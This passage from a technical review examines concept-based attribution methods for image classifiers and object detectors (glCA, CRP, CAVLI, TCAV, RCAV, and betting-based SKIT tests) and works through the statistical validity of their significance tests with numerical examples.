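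Motzkus and colleagues describe glCA as a debugging tool, and when they found attribution on surfboards in detections of persons, they called for further debugging. An engineer looking for faults does not need an error rate for every suspicion if each one is easy to check. Here, the engineer can check by painting out the surfboard and running the detector again.

That is a good defence of glCA when a map points to a problem. It is weaker when the map shows nothing, because few people follow up a reassuring result, and the tester may wrongly clear the detector. The defence also does not cover claims about how often a detector relies on a concept, because the tester would need to know how many of the maps are false alarms.

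### Concept Relevance Propagation

Motzkus and colleagues built on Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues presented in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). CRP also interrupts the LRP pass at a chosen layer, but it uses the layer's own channels instead of a learned vector. The tester keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the others to zero and continues the pass back to the pixels.

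In the three-channel example, the first channel gives (0.5, 0, 0), the second (0, 0.3, 0) and the third (0, 0, 0.2). These add up to the original relevance, so each channel has a definite share of the score, here 50%, 30% and 20%. glCA doesn't provide such shares because its vectors overlap. Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to compare how much different channels contributed to a single prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, they found that a channel for a dotted texture contributed most, while other channels responded to a red spot and black eyes.

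Channels have no labels, so a person has to name them. The tester looks at sample images for each channel and decides what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues choose the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction rather than most active, since a channel can be active without affecting the output. The tester needs no concept set and may discover features that nobody would have thought to collect images for.

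The main disagreement is over whether a channel corresponds to a concept at all. Motzkus and colleagues had difficulty finding single channels that matched the concepts they wanted to test, and argue that one channel need not contain everything the network encodes about a concept. Fong and Vedaldi's results support this, since they found that combinations of channels usually recognised a concept better than the best single channel. A vector is therefore the better choice for testing a concept chosen in advance, while CRP is more suitable for exploring a model without one. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) still includes both single channels and learned directions as ways to look for a concept in a layer.

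In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) extended CRP to detectors, including YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They start from the score of one class in one box, as in glCA's option for single detections. To measure the use of surroundings, they calculate the fraction of a channel's positive attribution that lies outside the object's box. For "person" detections in YOLOv6, they found channels that responded to kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water.

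To cover 80% of the relevance, a tester had to examine 22% of the channels in YOLOv6 and 52% in YOLOv5, using a version of LRP that follows only positive contributions. In a layer with 512 channels, 22% would be about 115 channels, each with its own set of sample images to review. When the researchers switched off the most relevant channels first, the scores fell faster if they had ranked the channels with LRP-ε than with the positive-only rule. Ranking by activation was the least effective method in all four networks they tested.

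Dreyer and colleagues also show how to follow up a suspicious map. They noticed that frisbee detections used channels for dogs. After they painted the dog out of one image, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They then left the images unchanged and set the dog channels to zero. This lowered the frisbee score (before conversion to a probability) by about 6% when a dog was present, but made no significant difference when there was no dog. This negative control makes it unlikely that the drop came simply from damaging the network.

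In the same test with persons and surfboards, switching off person channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detections. This may be because 97% of the training images with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. An attribution map alone would not have shown how unequal the two effects are.

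### Comparing two maps with CAVLI

Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023), in *CAVLI*, took a different approach, which avoids altering a backward pass. They compute one map of where the concept is and another of what mattered for the decision, and measure how well the two agree. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, with a different random selection of patches hidden in each.
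3. For each copy, record the class score and the concept sensitivity, which is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move along the concept vector.
4. Fit one linear model that predicts the concept sensitivity from which patches are visible, and another that predicts the class score. Each model gives every patch a weight.
5. Calculate the correlation γ between the two sets of weights and multiply it by the concept sensitivity of the original image.

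Unlike glCA, CAVLI gives a single number for each image, the Concept Dependency Score, so a tester can compare images without interpreting a map by eye. However, CAVLI needs many runs of the network, and Shukla and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

The score has two weaknesses. First, a patch can matter to the concept and the decision for different reasons. A tyre might influence the "wheel" sensitivity through its round shape and the "car" score through its dark colour, and the correlation would count this as agreement. glCA handles this better because it keeps only relevance that passes through the channels in the concept vector. Second, the last step multiplies γ by the sensitivity, so two negative values give a positive score. If γ is −0.5 and the sensitivity is −0.4, the score is 0.2, the same as if both were positive.

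To validate the score, Shukla and colleagues averaged it over 100 images per class and compared it with the TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when activations move slightly along the concept vector. For zebras, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.6 across the twelve cases in their table (four concepts in each of three networks). Some agreement is inevitable, though, because both scores use the same concept sensitivity. Shukla and colleagues also write that "stripes" has the highest score in GoogLeNet and ResNet, but their table has "grassland" ahead in both, at 0.26 against 0.17 in GoogLeNet and 0.26 against 0.23 in ResNet. It is hard to tell from these results whether the score measures what it should.

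In a further experiment, the researchers trained a smile classifier on data in which women smiled more often than men. The average scores were 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 for smiling men. The higher score for women matches the bias the researchers had created, but they give no margin of error for such small numbers.

### What has changed since glCA

Among methods for classifiers, *Visual-TCAV* (2024) is the most similar to glCA. It also uses CAVs to show where a network recognises a concept and to estimate how much the concept contributed to a class. Work from 2025 and 2026 draws concepts from different sources and measures their effect differently, but it does not provide a test for a single detection with a known error rate.

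The tester may no longer need labelled images. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) attaches a small network to an image classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The tester can then type in a concept, and gradients show which regions correspond to it. To measure the concept's contribution, the method replaces the channels most important for that concept with an average value, one after another, and records how far the class score falls. This intervenes on the model, whereas glCA only divides up a score. But the channels may also serve other concepts, which could account for part of the fall. Small concepts remain difficult to locate. On Broden images, only about 7% of the highlighting for object parts fell on the marked part, compared with 23% for whole objects.

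Another approach is to look for concepts in the detector's activations instead of choosing them in advance. *BlueGlass* (2025) applies this to Grounding DINO, a transformer-based detector. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few units from a large collection, and inspected the detections that activated each unit most. One unit responded strongly to boxes containing hands, which the researchers interpret as a possible shortcut. As with CRP, a person has to name the units, and a strong response does not show that the unit affected the detection.

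*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives yes-or-no answers about sets of concepts instead of measuring how much each concept contributes. The method searches for a smallest set that preserves the model's output when all other concepts are erased, and for a smallest set whose erasure changes the output. If a model still recognises a person when only "head" and "arm" remain, the surfboard was unnecessary for that result, even if an attribution map highlighted it. The answer is formally guaranteed, but only for the concepts as the network represents them, so if the vector for "surfboard" has captured the sea, erasing "surfboard" will erase the sea.

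Other researchers edit the images instead of using concept vectors. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) kept objects from COCO unchanged and replaced their surroundings, then ran five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26. In images with a single object, new natural backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, with the largest increase in Faster R-CNN. Total detections fell by 31% to 44%. Pasting an object into a new photograph can leave traces that disturb a detector, but the researchers report the same pattern in unedited photographs with unusual combinations of object and scene.

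Zlotnikov and colleagues' results also show a limitation of glCA, which has no detection from which to start the backward pass when a detector misses a person because of unfamiliar surroundings. They found that lower scores alone did not explain most of the misses, and the detectors seemed to produce fewer usable candidate boxes. With a detector like SSD, whose candidate boxes are fixed, a tester could start from the box that best overlaps the missed person, however low its score. Motzkus and colleagues did not test this, and a map that starts from a score near zero may not be informative.

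## Deciding whether a concept score differs from chance

A statistical test needs a measure of the concept's effect and the distribution of that measure when there is no effect. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) was the first widely used test of this kind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced both TCAV and the CAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), and their conference paper followed in 2018. They designed TCAV for image classifiers, so it uses the class score for a whole image. For a detector, the counterpart would be the class score of one candidate box.

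### The sensitivity score and the TCAV score

Let a be the activations that an image produces at the chosen layer, and hₖ(a) the score that the rest of the network computes from them for class k, before any conversion to a probability. The sensitivity score, the same rate of change that CAVLI uses, is the directional derivative of hₖ along the concept vector v:

S = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε = ∇hₖ(a) · v.

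The gradient ∇hₖ(a) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. In an example with two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A step of 0.01 along the concept vector therefore raises the class score by about 0.004.

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. If 140 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.7. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 4. A concept that strongly raises the class score in half of the images and strongly lowers it in the other half gets a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as a concept with no consistent effect.

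### The original t-test

Any two groups of images, even random ones, produce a concept activation vector (CAV), and that vector produces a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to test whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. The t statistic is the mean score minus 0.5, divided by the standard error (the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number). A t far from zero in either direction gives a small p-value. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. They set that number at two, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

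The test seemed to filter out unreliable results. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Later researchers often use a two-sample version of the test. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 CAVs with the same concept images and different random images, and a second group of CAVs that each separate one random set from another. They compare the two groups' average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which finds its concepts automatically in image patches, also compares concept scores with scores from pairs of random sets. The average random score is usually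 very close to 0.5, so the one-sample and two-sample versions test nearly the same thing.

The null hypothesis is that the TCAV score of this concept set, averaged over all the random images the tester might have drawn, equals 0.5 or the average score of random CAVs. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), which applies TCAV to recordings of brain activity, states the hypothesis differently: half of the examples have positive sensitivity, and half have negative or zero sensitivity. Neither version specifies how far from 0.5 the score of a single random direction tends to be.

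Rejecting this hypothesis shows that vectors built from these concept images have an average score other than 0.5. The score does not measure the effect's size, and rejection does not show that the vectors capture the intended concept. For example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested it for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and matched what a dermatologist would expect, but the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, and guessing gives 50%. Replacing the random comparison images with images that lacked the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often the most similar to each other. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

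### Why ordinary directions pass the t-test

Random directions have an average TCAV score of 0.5 because v and −v are equally likely, and reversing v flips the sign of every sensitivity. A single random direction can still score far from 0.5 because images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a direction that raises the class score for one zebra image often raises it for most of them.

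In the extreme case, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights after the chosen layer. The gradient is then the same for every image, so every direction has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. The scores of random directions still average 0.5, although none of them is 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers for this reason.

In earlier layers the scores lie in between. If sensitivities within the class are normally distributed, and the class average varies as much across random directions as individual images vary around that average, the TCAV scores of random directions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

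A worked example shows what the t-test makes of such a layer. Subtract 0.5 from every score, so that zero means no consistent effect. A tester measures 500 random directions, whose scores are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and so have a standard deviation of 0.289. The tester also trains CAVs for a concept 30 times, and their scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

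√(0.05²/30 + 0.289²/500) = 0.0158,

so t = 0.1/0.0158, or about 6.3. The p-value is below one in ten million. If the tester compares the 30 scores with zero instead, t is about 11.

Yet 400 of the 500 random directions (80%) have scores at least as far from zero as the concept's 0.1, so by this measure the concept has a weaker effect than most random directions. The t-test rejects the null hypothesis because it compares averages, and the average score of many random directions is very close to zero even though few of the individual scores are. With ten times as many retrainings and random directions, t would rise to 20, but the share of random directions with scores at least as far from zero as the concept's would stay at 80%.

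The 30 retrainings share the same concept images, so they mostly show how reproducible one vector is and do not provide 30 separate pieces of evidence about the concept. Similarly, measuring one person's height 30 times would show that the person is not exactly average height, but not that their height is unusual.

A t-test that treats retrainings as independent can produce far too many false positives when they all use the same concept images. Suppose a tester labels 50 random photographs as the "concept" and computes the difference of means between them and 50 other random photographs, repeating this 30 times with a fresh comparison set each time. All 30 vectors include the average of the same "concept" photographs, which contributes half of their variance, so any two vectors have a correlation of 0.5. The t-test then underestimates the standard error by a factor of √31, or about 5.6. If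 the tester uses it to check whether one image's average sensitivity differs from zero, with normally distributed noise and a 5% significance level, the false positive rate is about 72%. With 500 retrainings, it is over 90%. Extra retrainings make the problem worse because they shrink the estimated standard error without adding concept images.

### RCAV: a finite step and shuffled labels

Pfau and colleagues changed both the score and the test in their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). Instead of a gradient, they take a step of fixed length α along the concept vector and record the change in the probability pₖ of the class:

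s = pₖ(a + αv/|v|) − pₖ(a).

If the probability of "zebra" rises from 0.70 to 0.74 after a step towards "striped", that image has a score of 0.04.

A finite step can reveal effects that the gradient misses. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, a₁ − 3), where a₁ is an activation that equals 1 for some image. The gradient is zero because a tiny increase in a₁ changes nothing, but an increase of 10 would raise the output from 0 to 8. Pfau and colleagues used α = 10 throughout and suggest choosing a step for which the image scores lie between 0.001 and 0.1. In a benchmark with planted concepts, RCAV's image scores followed the true effect, while the gradient-based scores did no better than chance. However, a long step can produce activations that no real image would. To avoid this, Nicolson and colleagues scaled the step to the average size of the layer's activations when they moved activations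 along CAVs in other experiments.

For a whole class, the RCAV score is the share of images with s ≥ 0, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. It still depends only on the sign of s for each image.

To find out which scores could arise by chance, Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels in the concept set. If the set contains striped, dotted and zigzag patterns, each image keeps its activations but gets a label at random, so the new "striped" group is an arbitrary mixture. They train a vector on the shuffled labels, compute its class score, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as the real one:

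p = (number of shuffles with |S_shuffled| ≥ |S_real|) / (number of shuffles).

This is a permutation test. It compares one real score with the whole distribution of shuffled scores, so running more shuffles does not in itself shrink the p-value. If the shuffled scores in the worked example had the same spread as the random-direction scores, p would be 0.8.

The test can also stop early once 26 of a planned 500 shuffles have matched or beaten the real score, because p must then exceed 0.05. In the example, that would take about 33 shuffles. Pfau and colleagues report that RCAV needed a quarter of TCAV's computing time on average. The number of shuffles also limits how small p can get, which matters when the tester must correct for many tests.

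The null hypothesis of this permutation test is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. This is a stronger claim than that the concept has no effect on the model's output for the class. If a layer encodes stripes but later layers ignore them, the labels are related to the activations, so the null hypothesis is false even though stripes have no effect on the output. The guarantee of at most 5% false positives does not cover this case, so negative controls are needed to measure how often the test wrongly reports an effect.

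### Two negative controls

Pfau and colleagues tested colours on aprons and textures on great white sharks, two ImageNet classes that seem unrelated to those concepts, and treated every significant result as a false positive. They ran the tests in five layers spread over the depth of GoogLeNet. With TCAV's t-test, all results were false positives, both before and after a Bonferroni correction. With RCAV, the false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures before correction, and 0% for both after correction.

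They then varied the score and the test separately to see which change was responsible. The rates below are for textures on sharks, before correction. "Random vectors" means that the null distribution came from directions drawn at random, without training.

| Test | With the RCAV score | With the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

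The choice of test makes a larger difference than the choice of score. Replacing the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, lowers the error rate from 93% to 13% with the RCAV score. With the TCAV score, the error rate is still 60% under the permutation test, so adding this test to existing TCAV code is unlikely to achieve RCAV's error rates.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix the t-test, because the correction lowers the significance threshold somewhat, and the t-test's p-values can be extremely small. In the worked example, the concept would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

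These percentages probably rest on very few tests. Pfau and colleagues mention four colours and three textures, which across five layers would make 20 colour tests and 15 texture tests. 5% would then be 1 in 20 tests, and 13%, 40% and 93% would be 2, 6 and 14 in 15. The gap between the t-test and shuffled labels is too wide to be luck, but random vectors and shuffled labels differ by only four tests. Even 15 independent tests with no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, and these tests are not independent, because different layers of one network process the same images.

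A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether the negative controls are really negative. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they chose pairs that looked unrelated and couldn't check whether they were. GoogLeNet may have learned that aprons are often white, or that great white sharks are smooth. If so, some of the t-test's detections were correct and RCAV missed them. RCAV's false positive rate of 0% doesn't show that it can detect real effects, because a test that never rejected the null hypothesis would have the same rate.

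To address the worry about misses, the researchers repeated two experiments from the TCAV paper. RCAV still found some concepts significant in some layers, whereas the t-test found every concept significant in every layer. The t-test result is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' report that their test had filtered out "dotted" for zebras, although the two teams may have used different layers or settings. The right answers are also unknown in these experiments. For example, no one has established whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

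An untrained network would be a cleaner control, because it cannot have learned to use any concept. Pfau and colleagues considered this but noted that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false positive rate there might not hold in trained ones.

The best independent support comes from a case where the answer is nearly certain. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which Kim co-wrote, uses noisy images of vertical or horizontal bars, coloured red or green independently of their orientation. A small network learned to identify the orientation with 100% accuracy on test images, so it had no reason to use colour. TCAV's t-test nevertheless gave a significant result for colour in two of the network's three layers. The sensitivity to colour was positive in two layers and negative in the third, and it was smaller than the sensitivity to orientation. The network may have responded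 slightly to colour, in which case the test correctly detected a real effect, but a tester who wants to know whether the network relies on colour would still draw the wrong conclusion.

Together, the bars and the two ImageNet controls are a good reason not to use the t-test to decide whether a concept matters, but they are much weaker evidence that RCAV's false positive rate is low in general.

### What should count as chance?

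Shuffling labels is only one way to produce the null distribution for the permutation test. Each method tests a slightly different hypothesis about the concept.

Random vectors are the easiest to produce because they need no images or training, but they are a weak baseline. A layer may have 100,000 activations, while real images differ mainly along far fewer directions. A random vector barely aligns with any of these directions, whereas a vector trained on images does, whatever the images show. This may be why random vectors gave more false positives than shuffled labels in the shark experiment. Later reports can omit the distinction between the two baselines. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which uses RCAV to decide which directions have a significant influence, describes its test only as a comparison with random directions.

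A vector trained to separate two sets of random photographs is a fairer comparison because it follows directions along which real images vary. Nicolson and colleagues already compute such vectors for their t-test. They could instead use the scores to count how many of these vectors score at least as far from 0.5 as the concept does. The remaining weakness is that a concept set is more uniform than a random one. Fifty close-ups of striped fabric share their framing and lighting as well as their stripes, and any equally uniform set of images might score further from 0.5 than the random sets do.

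Shuffled labels remove part of this problem because the real and shuffled vectors come from the same images. If all the texture images are close-ups, that can't explain a difference between the real vector and the shuffled ones. But shuffling doesn't control for a feature that accompanies the concept. If the striped images have higher contrast than the dotted ones, the real labels also separate high contrast from low, which shuffled labels don't, so contrast alone could make the score for "striped" significant. Nicolson and colleagues produced such a case with artificial images in which only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network recognised every striped triangle in the test images and so probably did not need the colour.

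The most demanding comparison is with other real concepts. To support a claim that surfboards matter for "person", a tester could compute the scores of 200 other concepts from Broden and see where "surfboard" ranks. If its score beats those of 98% of random vectors but only half of the other concepts, the direction is not arbitrary, but the detector is no more sensitive to surfboards than to a typical named concept. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs partly make this comparison by using related concepts instead of random images as the comparison group, as does RCAV.

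Other concepts make an imperfect null distribution because some of them do matter. If the 200 include "face" and "arm", these will score high for "person" and make it harder for "surfboard" to stand out. The result also depends on which concepts the tester includes. The rank is therefore better read as a comparison of importance than as a p-value for the hypothesis that the concept makes no difference.

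For most purposes, shuffled labels are the best default of the four, and a concept's rank among other concepts is a useful second figure. Showing only that a concept scored higher than random vectors establishes very little.

### Current practice

The t-test remains standard despite these criticisms. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe the standard procedure as averaging TCAV scores over several runs and then applying a two-tailed t-test. They study how much the scores vary between runs, and recommend several runs with a modest number of random images in each to get stable scores. This makes the average more reproducible, but a meaningless direction can also have a reproducible score.

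Schnoor and colleagues drop the t-test. In α-TCAV, they divide each image's sensitivity by τ, its standard deviation over possible samples of concept and comparison images, and convert the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive:

probability = Φ(S/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A sensitivity of 0.2 with τ = 0.1 gives Φ(2), or 98%. The class score is the average of these probabilities over the class's images. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise and no prior reason to expect either sign.

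This avoids counting retrainings as independent evidence, because τ includes the uncertainty from the concept images. It also gives less than full weight to tiny sensitivities that are within the noise. But it measures how certain the sign is, and with enough images the sign becomes certain for any direction whose true effect is not exactly zero. A probability of 98% therefore doesn't show whether the concept affects the class more than an arbitrary direction would.

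Nicolson and colleagues keep the t-test but also advise testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether they overlap, and checking whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears in the image. They recommend testing several layers because CAVs for the same concept in different layers do not have equivalent effects on the network. In a network trained on artificial shapes, the scores for "cross" were positive in one layer and negative in the next, although CAVs recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. When they tested 16 concepts on 6 classes in ResNet-50, the layers were evenly split between positive and negative in only about 2% of cases, and substantially divided in 14%. A significant result from a single layer is therefore evidence only about that layer, and a tester who picks the layer after seeing the scores can often get the preferred sign.

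All these tests apply to a class, but the question about a detection concerns one image. RCAV's image score might make it possible to test a single image. A tester could move the activations of one photograph along the "surfboard" vector, record the change in the person's score, and compare it with the changes along 500 vectors trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled vectors would supply the repetitions that a single detection lacks. Pfau and colleagues computed p-values only for whole classes, so their controls do not show how often such a test would be wrong. It would also test the surfboard alone, without checking whether the sea and the beach already account for the score.

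## Testing concept importance for one image by conditional independence

In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Teneggi and Sulam developed tests that can take into account other concepts, such as the sea and the beach. One of these tests works on a single image.

Like glCA, the tests divide the model at one layer. The activations a at that layer are called an embedding here, and the late part of the model, h, turns them into a class score ŷ = h(a). Each concept j has a concept vector, written cⱼ here because v will stand for a bet. The concept value zⱼ = cⱼ · a, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, measures how much of the concept the embedding contains.

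### Three null hypotheses

Take the class "dog" and the concepts "stick", "tail" and "paws". The *global* null hypothesis is that the dog score is independent of the stick value over a population of images:

Ŷ ⊥ Z(stick).

Independence means that knowing one value tells the tester nothing about the other. The *global conditional* null hypothesis is that the stick value adds nothing once the other concept values are known:

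Ŷ ⊥ Z(stick) | Z(tail), Z(paws).

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a tail and paws, and the other half show neither. The average dog score is 0.9 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, and a stick makes no difference to the score within either half. But sticks appear in 30% of the photographs with a tail and paws and in only 5% of the rest. The average score is then 0.79 for photographs with a stick and 0.44 for those without, so the global null hypothesis is false even though the global conditional null hypothesis is true.

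The *local conditional* null hypothesis concerns one photograph. The tester fixes the tail and paws values at those observed in the photograph, draws many embeddings that share them, and computes the dog scores. The tester then repeats this with the stick value fixed as well. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution:

h(A given tail, paws and stick) has the same distribution as h(A given tail and paws),

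where A is a randomly drawn embedding. In general, the tester can fix any set S of other concepts.

The global conditional null hypothesis can be false even when the local one is true for a particular photograph. Suppose a different model ignores sticks when a tail or paws are present, but when neither is, its average score is 0.3 with a stick and 0.1 without one. The global null is false because sticks affect the score in some photographs. The local null is true for a photograph with the tail and paws in full view, but false for one that shows only a stick. In the stick-only case, fixing the stick value gives an average score of 0.3, compared with 0.11 when the tester leaves it free, since only 5% of photographs without a tail or paws have a stick.

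### Orthogonal does not mean independent

If the late part is linear, the score is w · a for some weights w. The sensitivity that TCAV uses is then w · c, which is zero when the weights and the concept vector are orthogonal (at right angles). Teneggi and Sulam prove that, for embeddings with at least three dimensions, this orthogonality and the score's independence from the concept are separate properties, and neither implies the other.

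For the first direction, take embeddings of length 1 that can point anywhere in three dimensions. Let the score be the first activation and the concept value the second, so that w = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal. The squares of the activations add up to 1, so a concept value of 0.9 limits the score to between −0.44 and 0.44, while a value of 0 allows anything from −1 to 1. The concept value carries information about the score even though the vectors are orthogonal.

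The reverse case is easiest to see without the restriction to length 1. Suppose the second activation equals minus the first plus noise that is independent of the first. With c = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the concept value is the first activation. The score is the sum of the two activations, which equals the noise, so it is independent of the concept value even though w · c = 1.

Teneggi and Sulam use this result to justify testing for independence instead of inspecting vectors. The result also limits what their tests can show. They test whether the score and the concept value vary together across real images, rather than how the score responds to a change, which is sensitivity. The score and the concept value may vary together because both vary with a third feature.

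### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam test by betting against the null hypothesis instead of computing a p-value from a fixed amount of data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, describe the idea as a game between a forecaster and a sceptic. A forecaster who believes the null hypothesis should accept any bet that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the sceptic multiplies her money many times through such bets, this is evidence against the null hypothesis.

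The sceptic starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and each round changes it to

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ · (1 + vₜκₜ).

The betting fraction vₜ is the share of her wealth she risks, and the payoff κₜ, between −1 and 1, is the result of the bet. The game is fair if the payoff averages zero under the null hypothesis, whatever happened in earlier rounds:

E[κₜ | earlier rounds] = 0.

Her expected wealth then stays at 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that her wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. At a significance level of α = 0.05, she can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as her wealth reaches 20.

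Her wealth at each round is an e-value. As *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains, an e-value is never negative and has an expectation of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α, in any round. The sceptic can therefore check her wealth after every round and stop when she likes, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the false positive rate.

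If she always bets half her wealth and every payoff is 0.4, her wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. It reaches 18.5 after 16 rounds and 22.2 after 17, when she rejects. A weaker effect, with payoffs of 0.1, takes longer to establish because her wealth grows by a factor of only 1.05 per round, so she needs 62 rounds to reject.

If the null hypothesis is true and payoffs of 0.4 and −0.4 are equally likely, one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 50 of each, she has 0.13 left. Her expected wealth is still 1 because a few lucky runs make up for many losses.

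The bettor must choose the fraction vₜ before seeing the round's data. Any such choice keeps the game fair, but a poor one can make the test miss a real effect. If 60% of payoffs are 0.9 and 40% are −0.9, someone who bets everything each round will almost certainly lose nearly all her wealth, while someone who bets a fifth will grow richer in the long run. Teneggi and Sulam use the online Newton step, a rule that adjusts the fraction after each round. In the rule's usual form, a first payoff of 0.4 moves the fraction from 0 to 0.77, and a payoff of −0.4 in the next round moves it back to 0. The formula printed in both versions of their paper would instead set the fraction to 1 after every win, which is probably a misprint.

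### How to construct a fair bet

To test whether two distributions are the same, the tester draws X from one and X̃ from the other in each round, and uses the payoff

κ = tanh(ρ(X) − ρ(X̃)).

Here ρ is any function chosen before the round. If the distributions are the same, X and X̃ are equally likely to come in either order, so a difference of 0.9 is as likely as −0.9. The function tanh keeps the payoff between −1 and 1 and gives opposite differences opposite payoffs, so the payoff averages zero and the game is fair.

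The choice of ρ affects only the test's power. Teneggi and Sulam base ρ on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. They measure similarity with a kernel, and ρ(x) is the average similarity of x to earlier draws from the first distribution minus its average similarity to earlier draws from the second.

The method for producing X and X̃ depends on the null hypothesis. For the global null, the tester uses the sequential kernelized independence test (SKIT), which Podkopaev and colleagues introduced in 2023. In each round, the tester takes two images and swaps their values for the concept "stick". If the scores are independent of these values, the swapped pairs have the same distribution as the real ones.

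For the global conditional hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam's c-SKIT uses conditional randomisation, which Candès and colleagues published in 2018. The tester replaces each image's stick value with a random draw from the distribution of stick values among images with the same tail and paws values. The draw does not use the dog score. If the stick value adds no information about the dog score beyond the tail and paws values, the replacement leaves the joint distribution of the score and concept values unchanged. If it does add information, the replacement breaks its link to the score and the bettor can profit.

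### The single-image test, step by step

The third test, x-SKIT, takes one image's concept values, the concept to test and a set S of other concepts. For "stick" with S containing "tail" and "paws", it runs as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and a betting fraction of 0.
2. Compute ρ from the scores of all earlier rounds.
3. Draw an embedding from those that share the image's values for "tail", "paws" and "stick".
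4. Draw another from those that share its values for "tail" and "paws", with "stick" left free.
5. Run the late part of the model on both embeddings to get two dog scores.
6. Compute the payoff κ as tanh of the difference between ρ for the first score and ρ for the second.
7. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vκ.
8. If the wealth has reached 1/α, reject the null hypothesis and report the number of rounds, called the rejection time.
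9. Otherwise, update the betting fraction and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

For example, suppose earlier rounds gave scores of 0.8 and 0.9 with the stick value fixed, and 0.5 and 0.7 with it free. The new scores are 0.85 with it fixed and 0.6 with it free. A Gaussian kernel of width 0.2 gives scores that differ by d a similarity of exp(−d²/0.08), so ρ is 0.48 for the first new score and −0.42 for the second. The payoff is tanh(0.90) = 0.72, and a bettor who had risked half her wealth would now have 1.36 times her previous wealth. If the new scores had been swapped, the payoff would have been −0.72.

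The random draws provide the repetitions. In Teneggi and Sulam's experiments, the draws are embeddings of real images, so the test avoids the unrealistic activations that RCAV's long steps can produce. However, the only information x-SKIT uses about the image is its concept values, so it treats two photographs with the same values for all the listed concepts identically, even if the model gave one a dog score of 0.9 and the other 0.2.

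### Checks on synthetic data

Teneggi and Sulam first checked the tests on random numbers for which they knew the right answers. They generated three concept values, the third of which depended on the first, and computed the output as

Y = sigmoid(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + a little noise.

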